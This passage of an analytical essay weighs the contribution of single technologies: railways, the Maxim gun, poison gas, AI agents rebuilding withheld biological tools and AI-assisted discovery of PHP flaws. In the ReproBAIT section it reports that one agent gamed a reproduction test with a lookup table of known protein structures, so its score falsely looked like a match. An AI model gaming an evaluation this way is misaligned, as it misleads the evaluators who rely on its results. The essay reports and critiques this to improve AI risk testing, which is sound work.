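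Hornbeck and Rotemberg's estimate is larger because they dropped Fogel's assumption that resources are worth as much in one use as in another. Under that assumption, if expensive transport makes a factory shrink, its workers and materials produce something equally valuable elsewhere, and the country loses only the extra spending on freight. Hornbeck and Rotemberg found that nineteenth-century factories were generally too small for this to be true. Firms may have been unable to borrow enough to expand, or may have kept output low to charge higher prices. On average, firms spent about 80 cents for every dollar of sales. If a factory grew and kept that ratio, $80 of additional inputs would produce $100 of goods, a net gain of $20 for the country. Better market access led factories to grow in many counties, and gains of this kind make up most of the 5.5%.

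David had criticized Fogel on related grounds in 1969. If production gets cheaper as it expands, cheap transport is worth more than the freight charges it saves. In either case the social saving is no longer an upper limit, since it leaves out the value of the activities that would have shrunk.

The 5.5% depends on how much of the 20-cent difference was a real surplus. If the census missed some of the manufacturers' costs, the true gain was smaller. Many immigrants came to the United States in this period, and fewer might have come to a poorer country, so Hornbeck and Rotemberg also estimated the loss if the population fell until workers were as well off as before. The loss rose to 27%. Much of that loss to the American economy as a whole reflects the absence of people who would have lived and worked somewhere else.

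### Rebuilding withheld biological tools

The railway studies suggest comparing a technology that is claimed to be irreplaceable with the best alternative after people have had time to adapt, at the price that alternative would have had if the technology didn't exist. They also suggest checking what the measure leaves out, because omissions can matter more than the choice of alternative. Allowing for new canals and roads lowered Fogel's total by about one percentage point, while including factories raised it by more than five.

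The same reasoning applies when a developer withholds an AI tool. Some developers of AI tools for biology publish a paper but keep the code and the trained model private, to protect their business or to prevent misuse. This achieves little if other people can easily build a substitute. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested whether coding agents, AI systems that write and run software by themselves, could do so. AISI announced the results in October 2026 in *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?*

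*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, in which agents tried to rebuild three tools. ProteinMPNN proposes amino-acid sequences for a protein of a given shape. RFdiffusion3 generates protein structures, and the test covered only its simplest function. The third tool designs molecules. Its code is private, and the researchers don't name it because of commercial sensitivity. Each agent had 12 hours, one graphics processor, training data and either the abstract or the full text of the tool's paper, but no internet access. Four agents made three attempts at each tool under each condition, 72 in all. The researchers then compared each rebuilt tool with the original on one main measure, with the original's score set at 100%.

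The average scores with the full paper were:

| Agent | ProteinMPNN | Private tool | RFdiffusion3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 109.5% | 100.7% | 22.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.5% | 99.5% | 99.6% (looked up known structures) |
| Kimi K3 | 92.0% | 99.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 76.7% | 99.9% | 18.2% |

Attempts cost $13 to $31 on average, depending on the tool. By comparison, dozens of academics worked on OpenFold, an earlier project to retrain the protein-structure model AlphaFold2 from scratch. Agents did nearly as well with only the abstract as with the full paper. For ProteinMPNN, the four agents averaged 84.5% with the abstract and 92.2% with the full paper. For the private tool, the full paper made almost no difference.

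Two of the three tools are already free to download, so a rebuilt copy of either gives nobody anything new. They were useful in the test because the researchers could run the originals for comparison. But the agents may have seen the published code in training and reproduced it from memory. An automated check found signs of this in 17 of the 24 attempts to rebuild ProteinMPNN, but in only three of the 24 attempts to rebuild the private tool.

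The private tool is therefore the real case of substitution, and every agent matched it on the main measure, the share of proposed molecules that were chemically valid. Muthupandiyan and colleagues point out that this measure left little room for improvement and doesn't establish that the molecules would have any biological effect. Unlike a ton of wheat, which is the same whether it arrives by train or by boat, valid molecules can differ in how useful they are. The results show that agents can replace one function of the tool, but not how well they could replace the rest.

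RFdiffusion3 shows why a high score needs checking. GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to match the original, but it had built a lookup table of known protein structures instead of a model that generates new ones. The best genuine attempts, both by Claude Opus 5, reached about 60%, and nearly all their structures lacked a feature common in natural proteins. The researchers counted no attempt as a clear success. This doesn't show that the agents can't reproduce the tool, because its published training code scored zero when the researchers ran it for the same 12 hours on the same hardware. Someone with more time and computing power might do better.

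The cost of an attempt also leaves out the training data, which the researchers supplied. Anyone trying to copy a private tool would first have to find suitable data, and for some tools that may be the hardest part. Muthupandiyan and colleagues suggest that controls on data deserve more study as a way to limit misuse. Every agent in the test received the data, so the scores don't measure how well such controls would work.

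## Shared credit: the machine gun and the means used with it

Fogel could imagine a country without railways and ask what boats and wagons would have carried instead. It is harder to isolate the effect of the machine gun, because the European armies that used it in Africa also had modern rifles, artillery, steamboats and African soldiers, all of which contributed to the conquest. Yet people often give the machine gun most of the credit. Hilaire Belloc satirised this confidence in the gun in an 1898 couplet: "Whatever happens, we have got / The Maxim gun, and they have not."

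Hiram Maxim's gun, invented in 1884, used the recoil of each shot to load and fire the next, at a nominal rate of about 600 rounds a minute. Earlier machine guns such as the Gatling needed someone to turn a crank.

### The case for the Maxim gun

John Ellis famously argued in *The Social History of the Machine Gun* (1975) that the gun let small European forces defeat much larger African armies and take territory that would otherwise have been very hard to win. The dates fit his argument, since Europeans ruled only 10% of Africa in 1870, according to Harvey's *Technological Resistance* (2020), and nearly all of it by 1914.

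One of the first battles to make the Maxim famous took place in what is now Zimbabwe. In October 1893, two columns fighting for Cecil Rhodes's British South Africa Company invaded the Ndebele kingdom and camped behind their wagons near the Shangani River. Zim Field Guide's *The Battle of Shangani*, which reprints the officers' reports, counts 672 white and 1,055 Shona people on the company's side, with five Maxims. Several thousand Ndebele attacked before dawn. Some came within 80 yards, but most stayed at the edge of the bush, 300 to 500 yards away. Sir John Willoughby reported to the War Office that after 20 minutes the five Maxims and two older machine guns had driven the attackers back. He estimated that 500 to 600 Ndebele were killed or wounded. The company lost one white soldier and between 23 and 50 Africans, some of them shot by its own guns.

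The battle of Omdurman in Sudan, on 2 September 1898, was far larger. Churchill, who rode with the cavalry as an officer, describes it in *The River War*. The British general Herbert Kitchener led 8,200 British and 17,600 Egyptian soldiers against a Mahdist army of perhaps 50,000. His force set out with 20 Maxims on land and 24 on gunboats. It destroyed the opposing army within about five hours. Churchill reports 9,700 Mahdists killed and 482 killed or wounded on Kitchener's side, a ratio of 20 to one.

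One episode in the battle is especially good evidence for the machine gun, although the Maxims were not the only weapons firing. Thousands of Mahdists were about to cut off the Camel Corps, whose animals were struggling over rocky ground, and the cavalry were preparing a desperate charge to save it. Then a gunboat came down the river and opened fire at short range with Maxims, quick-firing guns and rifles. The attack stopped, and the Camel Corps escaped. No infantry line was close enough to do the same.

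### The rifles and artillery beside it

At Shangani the company's men also had Martini-Henry rifles, two seven-pounder guns and a small Hotchkiss gun, and one Hotchkiss shell killed twelve people. When the Insukameni, the best Ndebele regiment, advanced across open ground, two or three Maxims and about 200 rifles fired on them. The Martini-Henry is a breech-loader, loaded at the rear of the barrel one cartridge at a time. If each rifle fired ten shots a minute, 200 could fire 2,000 rounds a minute, slightly more than three Maxims at their full nominal rate.

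Major Patrick Forbes, who commanded the columns, counted only 3,645 rounds fired from the rifles, Maxims and Nordenfelt gun together, plus 400 from the Gardner gun. Five Maxims firing continuously would have used 3,645 rounds in about 73 seconds. If Willoughby's casualty estimate is also right, the company hit someone with roughly every seventh bullet, much of the time in the dark. Shells account for some of the casualties, but at least one of the two figures is probably wrong. Forbes's total also combines the rifles and the Maxims, so nobody can use it to divide the credit between them.

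The defenders had other advantages that morning. The Ndebele had meant to attack at about ten the previous evening, but signal rockets alarmed them and they waited. Shona camped outside the wagons then ran into the Ndebele and raised the alarm. Willoughby thought the position of the Shona camp had helped prevent a more determined attack, and Forbes observed that most Ndebele shots went too high. The fighting at Shangani was therefore less simple than the story in *The Maxim Gun*, a short account of the weapon's use by the company's police, in which 50 soldiers with four Maxims hold off 5,000 Ndebele.

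Omdurman allows a rough comparison between rifles. The British infantry carried Lee-Metfords, which held several cartridges in a magazine, according to British Battles' *Battle of Omdurman*. The Sudanese battalions in the Egyptian army had single-shot Martini-Henrys. The first Mahdist attack stopped about 800 yards from the British but came within 300 yards of the Sudanese. The number of Maxims is a poor explanation for this gap, since the British and Egyptian forces nominally had ten land Maxims each. The rifles may not explain all of it, because training, artillery and the direction of the attack also differed.

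Later in the battle, a brigade under Hector MacDonald, most of it Sudanese, had three batteries of artillery and eight Maxims when it faced a fresh attack. According to Churchill, the guns did terrible damage, but the Sudanese soldiers fired wildly and had almost run out of cartridges, and the leading attackers got within about 100 yards. The Lincolnshire Regiment then arrived and ended the attack with its magazine rifles, firing an average of 60 rounds a man. Churchill was with the cavalry elsewhere on the field, so his account of this is presumably second-hand. He writes that "the power of the musketry" made the overall result certain, and would have done so even if the Mahdists had timed their attacks better.

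### Boats, quinine and African soldiers

An army had to reach the battlefield before its guns mattered. Daniel Headrick, a historian of technology, treated weapons as one part of a larger set of tools. *Imperialism and War Technology*, a summary of his 1979 article, begins with river steamboats, which carried small forces deep inland. Boats alone were not enough, because disease, especially malaria, killed more than half of the Europeans on some early nineteenth-century expeditions. Quinine, taken as a preventive, later made such expeditions much less deadly. Headrick describes firearms improving in steps, from better muzzle-loaders to breech-loaders and finally the Maxim gun.

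He also rejected the idea that the inventions made conquest inevitable. Harvey quotes him as writing that there was "no direct causal relationship between those innovations and imperialism". Europeans also needed a reason to invade. Headrick's later book, *Power over Peoples* (Princeton University Press), goes further, arguing that superior technology did not guarantee success because it worked only in particular environments and the people under attack could respond in unexpected ways.

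The soldiers were often African. In *Wars of Imperial Conquest in Africa* (1998), the historian Bruce Vandervort stresses how far Europeans relied on African troops and on rivalries between African states. More than two-thirds of Kitchener's regular soldiers belonged to the Egyptian army, and about 2,500 Arab irregulars advanced on the other bank of the Nile. In German East Africa in 1905, according to 1914-1918-online's *Colonial Policy, Colonial Conflicts and War before 1914*, 200 European officers and non-commissioned officers led 1,700 African soldiers and 700 African police. Such a force would have been weaker without its Maxims, but it needed its African members more, because they made up nearly all of it.

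### Battles with and without machine guns

Britain defeated the Ashanti kingdom, in what is now Ghana, in 1873–74, a decade before Maxim's invention. The British took Gatlings but apparently made little use of them, according to Magzter's *'We Have the Maxim'*. The Zulu War of 1879 provides a closer comparison. British troops with Martini-Henry rifles and no machine guns lost badly in January at Isandlwana, where they had neglected to build defences, and won in March at Kambula, where they fought from prepared ones. In July they won at Ulundi with two Gatlings. In these battles preparation seems to have mattered more than having machine guns.

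At Adwa in 1896, the defenders had modern arms too. Emperor Menelik II of Ethiopia had bought artillery and large numbers of rifles, and Churchill wrote that most of the weapons had come through French channels. Menelik's army defeated an Italian invasion. Harvey calls Ethiopia the only African state of the period to completely defeat a European attempt at conquest.

Adwa is strong evidence that European discipline was not enough to win without a large advantage in weapons. It is weaker evidence about machine guns in particular, because the Ethiopians had closed the gap mainly with rifles and artillery. They also outnumbered the Italians by several to one, and the Italian brigades had become separated during a night march. It is hard to tell how much each of these factors mattered, and most historical cases have the same problem.

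Firearms also helped African armies that eventually lost. Samori Touré, who ruled an empire in West Africa, had workshops to repair his guns and fought the French for years. Machine guns were most useful when an enemy attacked in the open. According to 1914-1918-online, opponents defeated in such attacks usually learned to avoid large battles and turned to guerrilla war.

The claim that the machine gun conquered Africa is therefore too strong. It probably made some victories quicker and easier, and on some occasions, such as the rescue of the Camel Corps, it may have been decisive. But even without it, Europeans with breech-loaders, artillery, steamboats, quinine and African troops would have been able to conquer most of the continent.

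### Wounds in the First World War

The machine gun is even more famous for its role in the First World War, when doctors recorded the cause of many wounds. The British official history attributes 58.51% of these wounds to shells and mortars, 38.98% to rifle and machine-gun bullets, 2.19% to grenades and 0.32% to bayonets. A contributor quotes these figures in the Great War Forum discussion *casualties due to artillery*, begun by attilio (2008). Records normally classed rifle and machine-gun wounds together because doctors could hardly tell them apart. Since rifles caused some of the bullet wounds, machine guns must have caused less than 39% of the total.

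The shares varied widely between armies. Bellamy and Zajtchuk, in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Conventional Weapons*, a chapter of a US Army medical textbook, collected these figures:

| Casualties | Bullets | Shells, grenades and mortar bombs |
|---|---|---|
| German wounded | 51% | 46% |
| German killed | 39% | 56% |
| British wounded, 1918 | 39% | 61% |
| French wounded | 30% | 58% |
| American wounded, 1918 | 14% | 85% |
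| American killed | 8% | 92% |

Bellamy and Zajtchuk suspect some of the data are unreliable or the armies fought differently. The figure for German dead comes from 14,486 cases, less than 1% of the war's battle deaths. French figures in the forum discussion also vary with the kind of fighting. Bullets caused 6.1% of French wounds at Verdun in August 1917, but 34% in Picardy in March 1918, when the armies were moving again.

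Statistics on the wounded could understate the effect of bullets if bullet wounds were more often fatal than other wounds. They were in the Bougainville campaign of 1944, in the Pacific, where American investigators had the dead examined in unusual detail. Bullets caused 34% of casualties there but 62% of deaths, and 58% of machine-gun wounds were fatal, compared with 11% of artillery wounds. In the First World War figures, however, bullets accounted for a smaller share of the dead than of the wounded among both Germans and Americans.

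A more serious problem is that a weapon can decide a battle without causing most of the wounds. The Western Front Association's *British Medical Casualties on the Western Front Part 2* emphasises the machine gun's value in defence, where its fire cut down whole divisions of attackers. Bullets also kept soldiers in their trenches, where shells hit them. Giving artillery 58% of the credit because it caused 58% of the wounds misses this effect.

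But rifles could also keep soldiers in trenches. Infantry weapons had already caused most of the casualties in the American Civil War and the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71. A British battalion in 1914 had two machine guns and roughly 900 riflemen trained to fire 15 aimed shots a minute. Together the riflemen could fire 13,500 rounds a minute and the machine guns 1,200, about 8% of the total. Few soldiers shoot that well under fire, and a machine gun could sweep a chosen strip of ground without relying on the nerve of hundreds of people. Still, massed rifle fire alone could probably have stopped many of the frontal attacks of 1914. Rifles compare much less well by 1918, when armies had far more machine guns and could hold a trench with fewer soldiers.

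### When removing one cause changes nothing

Suppose that a defending force has machine guns, rifles and artillery, and that any two of these are enough to stop an attack. If the force lacked any one of them, the other two would still stop the attack. Judged by what would change without it, each weapon therefore made no difference. But the three together did change the outcome, because the attack would have succeeded if the force had had none of them.

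This is a form of overdetermination. In the simplest case, each of several causes is enough to produce an outcome, so removing any one of them doesn't change the outcome. For example, two riflemen might hit the same person at the same moment, each with a fatal shot. With the three weapons, no single one is enough but any two are, so removing one still doesn't change the outcome.

Schatzberg's rule, that A caused B only if B would not have happened without A, fails here because, applied to each rifleman in turn, it implies that neither caused the death. The subtraction that defines marginal risk is still correct, but it measures only how much changes if one thing disappears and everything else stays. The three zeros therefore don't show that weapons had no effect on the attack.

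Acquiring machine guns would also make no difference to a defender who had none of the three weapons, because one weapon is not enough to win. Adding a weapon changes the outcome only when the defender already has exactly one of the other two.

### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a way of dividing the gains from cooperation that handles such cases. To apply it here, one would add the weapons one at a time, in every possible order, and note how much each contributes at the point it is added. A weapon's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders.

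Three weapons can arrive in six orders. In every order, the second weapon to arrive turns defeat into victory, while the first and third don't change the outcome. Each weapon comes second in two of the six orders, so each receives one third of the credit.

The general formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here φᵢ is the credit for means i, and n is the number of means. S is any group of the other means, including the empty group, and |S| is its size. The term v(S) is the outcome with that group alone, so the second bracket is how much adding i changes the outcome. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the means in which exactly that group comes before i. An exclamation mark denotes a factorial, such as 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6.

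The machine gun changes the outcome from 0 to 1 only when it is added to rifles alone or to artillery alone. Each of these two cases has a weight of 1! × 1! / 3! = 1/6, so the sum is again one third.

The credits add up to the whole effect, two means that contribute identically get the same credit, and a means that never adds anything gets none. But the method has serious limits.

This way of dividing credit needs an outcome for every combination of means. Three means have eight combinations, and ten have 1,024. Historians have evidence for only a few of these and must guess the rest. The equal division above assumes that any two weapons suffice, which may be false. MacDonald's brigade had artillery and Maxims, but the Mahdists kept coming until steady rifle fire arrived.

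The answer can also depend on how people list the means. If an expedition needs both a boat and rifles to succeed, each gets half the credit. If someone lists the cartridges separately from the rifles, each of the three gets a third, so the boat's share falls even though the expedition is the same.

If the question is historical, the orders in which the three means could be added shouldn't all get equal weight, because breech-loading rifles and modern artillery were already in use when Maxim built his gun. If those two were sufficient, the Maxim came third and added nothing to the result, though it may have made winning easier. A Shapley value is also not a forecast of what a ban would do. In the example, machine guns get a third of the credit, but banning them would prevent none of the victories.

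### Testing AI with the tools people will use

A test can make an AI model look useless if testers supply too little or too much other help. A model provided without the other things people need may seem useless, like a machine gun with no boat to carry it inland. The model is redundant if testers provide so much other help that people would succeed without it.

Suppose 2% of people complete a difficult biological design task with ordinary software, 3% with a chatbot, 4% with a specialised design tool, and 20% with both the chatbot and the tool. The chatbot adds one percentage point for people without the tool and 16 points for people who have it. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, 8.5 points, and the tool's is 9.5. Averaging shares out the total increase of 18 points fairly, but the average is the wrong number for deciding whether to release the chatbot. If the likely attackers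 already have the tool, the relevant figure is 16 points.

Testers should therefore evaluate a capability together with the tools, skills and other models that people would use with it, and state which of these they held fixed. Testing every combination is usually impossible, so they have to choose combinations based on the threat model. For a given kind of attacker, a useful minimum is to test the model alone, the attacker's likely equipment without the model, and the two together. That equipment should include other AI models, because several developers may each be able to show that withdrawing their own model would change nothing.

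The conditions that testers hold fixed, such as the training data that every agent received in the ReproBAIT experiment, can matter as much as the ones they vary. Users' skill is another such condition. A result from trained virologists is weak evidence of how novices would do with the same model, and a model that adds nothing for a novice working alone may add a great deal once that novice has an experienced partner.

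## Countermeasures: poison gas and the defences against it

A countermeasure is a defence or adaptation that reduces the effect of a new means of harm. Many of the armies that faced Maxim guns in Africa lost before they could find one. The targets of poison gas in the First World War were mostly industrial states with chemists and factories, and they began protecting their soldiers within weeks. Gas and masks developed side by side for more than three years, so the war is a good test of how much countermeasures reduce a weapon's effect.

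### From Ypres to 1918

The French fired tear gas at the Germans from August 1914, and the Germans used irritants against the British that October and the Russians in January 1915. *Gas Warfare*, on 1914-1918-online, describes all of these attacks as ineffective. The chemist Fritz Haber then proposed using chlorine. Two senior German commanders objected on moral and military grounds, but the Germans believed that the Allies made too few chemicals to retaliate in kind, according to Simon Jones in *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War* (2015).

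The attack came at about 5 p.m. on 22 April 1915, along 6 kilometres of front near Ypres in Belgium (Hughes, 2015, *100 years on*). French and Algerian troops had no protection, and many panicked. The Germans gained ground but did not break through. EBSCO's *Germany Uses Poison Gas Against Allied Troops* attributes this failure to poor planning and to resistance from other Allied troops, especially the Canadians.

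Two days later the Germans gassed the Canadians, who still had no masks. The Germans advanced again, but *The Second Battle of Ypres, 1915* notes that the novelty was already wearing off and that the German infantry lost heavily. Part of the first attack's effect had come from surprise, which faded before anyone had proper equipment. The Germans had counted on there being no reply, but the British used chlorine at Loos in September, five months after the first attack.

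Germany usually led in introducing new gases. The dates below are mostly from 1914-1918-online.

| Date | New German gas | Allied protection at the time |
|---|---|---|
| April 1915 | Chlorine | None, then improvised cloth pads |
| December 1915 | Phosgene | The British P Helmet, which reached troops at Ypres before the first attack |
| May 1916 | Diphosgene | Better masks, which reached troops during 1916 |
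| July 1917 | Mustard gas | Masks for the lungs, but little for the skin |

The Allies had nothing ready for chlorine, but when phosgene arrived eight months later, the British already had a mask in place. Mustard gas put the defenders behind again. It burned any exposed skin and lingered, so it could hurt soldiers days after an attack. The Allies were using it too by June 1918, about eleven months after the Germans first did, but neither side found a defence against it as good as the mask had been against chlorine.

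A mask also protects only a soldier who puts it on in time. Tim Cook, a historian of the Canadian army, argues that gas remained a serious threat after armies had masks. In his account, troops without good training were still vulnerable in 1918, when every army was firing large numbers of gas shells.

### Casualties

1914-1918-online gives estimates of the number killed and wounded by gas for the four countries with dependable data: 186,000 for the United Kingdom, 130,000 for France, 107,000 for Germany and 73,000 for the United States. These total 496,000, though according to the encyclopedia, wartime records make all such figures inaccurate. Hughes estimates one million for the whole war. Russians, for whom there are only rough guesses, presumably account for much of the difference.

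A common estimate is that gas killed about 90,000 soldiers, roughly 1% of those who died in the war. About 6,000 of them were British, around 3% of British gas casualties. British forces had well over two million killed and wounded, and gas caused less than a tenth of these casualties and less than 1% of the deaths. The British official history can't be used to rank gas against other weapons, because its shares for shells, bullets, grenades and bayonets already add up to 100%.

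Gas caused more than a quarter of American battle casualties. American troops did most of their fighting in 1918, when armies used gas most heavily, and they had less practice defending against it than the British or French.

More than half of the gas deaths were probably Russian, and Russian soldiers had far fewer masks. This is the best available sign of what gas could do to an army that lacked this defence, but it rests on the war's least reliable records, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

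### Was gas a failure?

L. F. Haber, an economic historian and the son of the chemist Fritz Haber, concludes in *The poisonous cloud* that gas was a failure. The broad course of the war supports him. Gas never produced the breakthrough its promoters had hoped for, it killed few people compared with shells and bullets, and each side soon had both masks and gas of its own. It also used up scarce talent. Many members of the British army's gas unit, the Special Brigade, came from universities and chemistry laboratories, according to The Wilson Quarterly.

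Palazzo (2000) argues in *Seeking Victory on the Western Front* that historians have underrated gas because they have not looked at how the British combined it with other weapons. In his account, the army made gas part of a new system of attack that cancelled the defenders' advantage in firepower. Gas shells could force German gunners to work in masks, which slowed them and wore them down while British infantry advanced.

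Suppose a battery normally fires 100 shells an hour, but only 60 when its crews are masked. If a gas bombardment keeps the masks on for five hours, the battery fires 200 fewer shells, even if nobody is hurt. Casualty statistics would not show this effect, but in Palazzo's terms the bombardment succeeded because the countermeasure, the mask, slowed the guns.

Haber asks what gas achieved as a weapon on its own, given what its users expected and spent, while Palazzo asks what gas added for an army that already had plenty of artillery and knew how to use it. Both answers may be correct, because something that does little alone can add a good deal in combination, as with the boat and the rifles on an African expedition.

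Palazzo's case still needs a comparison with the best alternative. A gun firing gas shells can't fire explosive shells at the same time, so gas added only the difference between its effect and that of the explosive shells it replaced. The heavy use of gas in 1918 suggests that gunners in every army thought it worth having for some tasks. It doesn't show that the advantage was large, because people will widely use something that is only slightly better than the alternative. The Germans were also using gas against British gunners, so some of each side's gain cancelled out. Gas may well have helped particular attacks in 1918 without changing the course of the war very much.

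### Why armies held back in the Second World War

Both sides entered the Second World War with gas and prepared to use it. Canada, for example, tested chemical weapons at a station in Alberta from 1941, as The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Canada and Gas Warfare* records. Yet gas was nearly absent from the battlefields, the main exception being China, where Japan used it repeatedly. Historians have offered four main explanations: deterrence, defences against gas, the availability of better weapons, and a taboo against using gas.

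Deterrence fits the pattern of gas use best. Italy gassed Ethiopians in 1935–36 and Japan gassed Chinese troops, and neither opponent could answer in kind. Germany, Britain and the United States could all retaliate against each other, and didn't use gas in battle. But the ability to retaliate can't be enough by itself, because both sides had it in 1918 and went on firing gas shells. By 1939 bombers could carry gas to cities, so starting a gas war risked more harm. Also, neither side had yet used gas against the other, and deterring a first attack is easier than stopping an exchange already under way.

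The defences were better. Britain had given civilians some 38 million masks by the start of the war, and armies trained with theirs, so attackers could expect to gain less from using gas. However, soldiers also had masks in 1918, when gas use was at its height, and masks didn't protect the skin. Ethiopian and Chinese troops mostly lacked both protection and the means to retaliate, so we can't tell from those two wars which lack mattered more.

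Tanks and aircraft gave armies other ways to break a defence, and a fast-moving army has little use for a gas that poisons ground it wants to cross. This largely explains why the Germans did not use gas in battle in 1940, when they hardly needed it. It explains less well why gas was not used in sieges or against the caves and bunkers of the Pacific islands, where the fighting was as static as in 1916.

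The taboo had legal backing, since the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas in war. But Italy had ratified the Protocol before it invaded Ethiopia and used gas there, and Germany, which held back from using gas on the battlefield, murdered Jews and others in gas chambers on an enormous scale. A review of Michael Freemantle's *Gas! Gas! Quick, Boys!* (2013) calls the universal abhorrence of chemical weapons "surprisingly recent" and notes that munitions experts on both sides in the First World War had described them as humane. In July 1944 Winston Churchill, by then prime minister, asked his military chiefs to consider gas attacks on Germany. They advised against it, partly because it was unlikely to be decisive and partly because Germany would retaliate.

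Their advice combines deterrence with a low expected gain, which is probably the best general explanation. Masks and rival weapons kept the gain low, so a moderate fear of retaliation was enough to deter the use of gas. The taboo may have mattered more indirectly, by making officers reluctant to plan for gas and leaving armies less ready to use it. In some years, several of these reasons may each have been sufficient.

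### The effect after defenders adapt

An estimate based on 22 April 1915 would have greatly exaggerated what chlorine could do a year later. An estimate based on 1916, when masks worked well, would have missed mustard gas. It helps to estimate the harm before and after defenders adapt separately:

added harm = h₁g + h₂(T − g) + C

Here h₁ is the harm per month before a defence is in place, h₂ the harm per month afterwards, g the length of the gap in months, T the whole period under study and C the cost of the defence. The formula assumes that the new attack doesn't replace an older one.

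Suppose a new kind of fraud costs its victims $100 million a month until banks find a defence and $10 million a month after that, and the defence costs $200 million. If the banks take eight months to find it, the total over three years is $800 million + $280 million + $200 million, or $1.28 billion. Someone who assumed that losses would stay at $100 million a month would have predicted $3.6 billion. If the banks had needed only one month, the total would have been $650 million.

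Some people never get the defence, and the averages don't show how much more they lose. If a fifth of the victims in this example stay unprotected, monthly losses after the gap are $28 million rather than $10 million, and the total rises to about $1.78 billion. Most of the later harm then falls on that fifth. Russian soldiers in the First World War were unprotected in this way, as are nearly all civilians in peacetime. So were the commuters whom the cult Aum Shinrikyo attacked with nerve gas in Tokyo in 1995.

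For some harms, only the delay before a defence arrives matters. The Germans had too few reserves at Ypres to exploit their surprise, but with more, the first gas attack might have done lasting damage to the Allied position before any masks arrived. The same is true of anything that spreads by itself or can't be undone, such as a pandemic that peaks in three months when a vaccine takes a year.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

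Software defenders also race to close gaps. On 21 October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, released emergency patches for two flaws that let an outsider run code on a server without logging in. The flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, each had a severity score of 9.2 out of 10 (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*).

The two critical PHP flaws were more than a decade old. Researchers had noticed several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but nobody could see how to exploit them, so the maintainers left them unfixed, as Whittaker (2026) explains in *PHP had a rough week for security*. In August 2026 the security firm Calif found the first critical flaw with help from OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit that OpenAI paid for. Getting from old bug to working attacks took two weeks, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT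 Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*. Google's security team Wiz independently found both flaws some weeks later, using GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes the two months of private work that followed, in which maintainers wrote the fixes and companies such as the network provider Cloudflare prepared protections. Large web hosts got the patches before the public. In the two days before the release, the cyber agencies of the EU and Britain advised organisations to take systems offline, and many did.

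Attackers had already begun. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the patches, and reports that mass activity began shortly after them. A day after the release Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked, according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*. (The BSI is Germany's cybersecurity agency.)

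Within a week, by 26 October, a researcher, Adel Karimi, had recorded 35 successful break-ins on decoy servers he had deliberately made easy to attack. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* also reports that a security company withdrew its claim that attackers had used the flaws against a European government agency. Two days later Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported that China-linked hackers had compromised 24 firewalls in a campaign against targets in four countries. On 23 November Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, described a new flaw that reopened the route the patches had closed.

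The gap therefore varied widely between owners. The big hosts had protection before most attackers knew what to look for. A small site that updated on the first day was exposed to the early attackers for about four days. Many servers run outdated versions of PHP, and the 21 October patches covered only versions 8.2 to 8.5, so some owners had to upgrade first. Others may not know that their device contains PHP.

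In December, *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) asked whether the response had been an overreaction. The small number of known breaches can't settle this, because we would expect few breaches if the shutdowns and early patches worked, but also if the flaws were too hard for most attackers to use. Whittaker thinks both are true, and that defenders were lucky. The shutdowns also did harm, including taking banks offline in Japan. That harm belongs in C even if no attacker ever got in.

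### When attackers and defenders have the same tools

OpenAI presented the case as proof that AI can catch such flaws before criminals do. Calif was more cautious, saying that it had used only generally available models and that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model. Criminals with similar knowledge could therefore have done the same work. When Kapoor and colleagues judged in 2024 that open models added little risk in this area, they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Here the defenders' advantage came from money for an audit, two months' notice and the cooperation of the large hosts, rather than from the model.

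Whether AI made PHP users safer depends on what would have happened without the audit, and the attempts of 17 October are the best clue. Whittaker suggests that skilled attackers had either stolen details of the flaws or found them independently. If they found them independently, the audit gave defenders time they would not otherwise have had. If they stole the details, the search for flaws helped the attackers, and without it the bugs of 2024 might have stayed harmless for years. Two teams found the same flaws within weeks, which makes independent discovery more plausible, but both used GPT-5.6 Sol, so they were less independent than Bell and Gray.

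The same tool can also help one side more than the other because their jobs differ. An attacker needs one working method and some unpatched servers. Defenders have to write a fix that breaks nothing and get it to millions of owners, and the patch can show attackers where to look. AI helps with part of this work. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that defenders used it to test the fixes. But Whittaker notes that the PHP Foundation is receiving more bug reports with about the same number of contributors. If AI speeds up the discovery of flaws while people still review and install repairs at the same pace, the gap between discovery and repair grows even when everyone has the same model.

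Over a longer period the balance may shift towards defenders. Unlike a gas mask, which a soldier has to put on at every attack, a good patch removes a flaw from a server permanently, and copying it costs almost nothing. Old software contains a limited number of old flaws, and defenders who find them first can eventually fix them all, which is a reason to search early and to fund repairs as well as searches. According to *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026), OpenAI's later plan for handling flaws found with AI lets maintainers decide who learns of them first. Server owners outside that first group wait longer for protection, so an estimate of the risk from a model that finds flaws needs to include how fast those owners can install a fix.

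## Cost reduction: when a cheaper means leads to more harm

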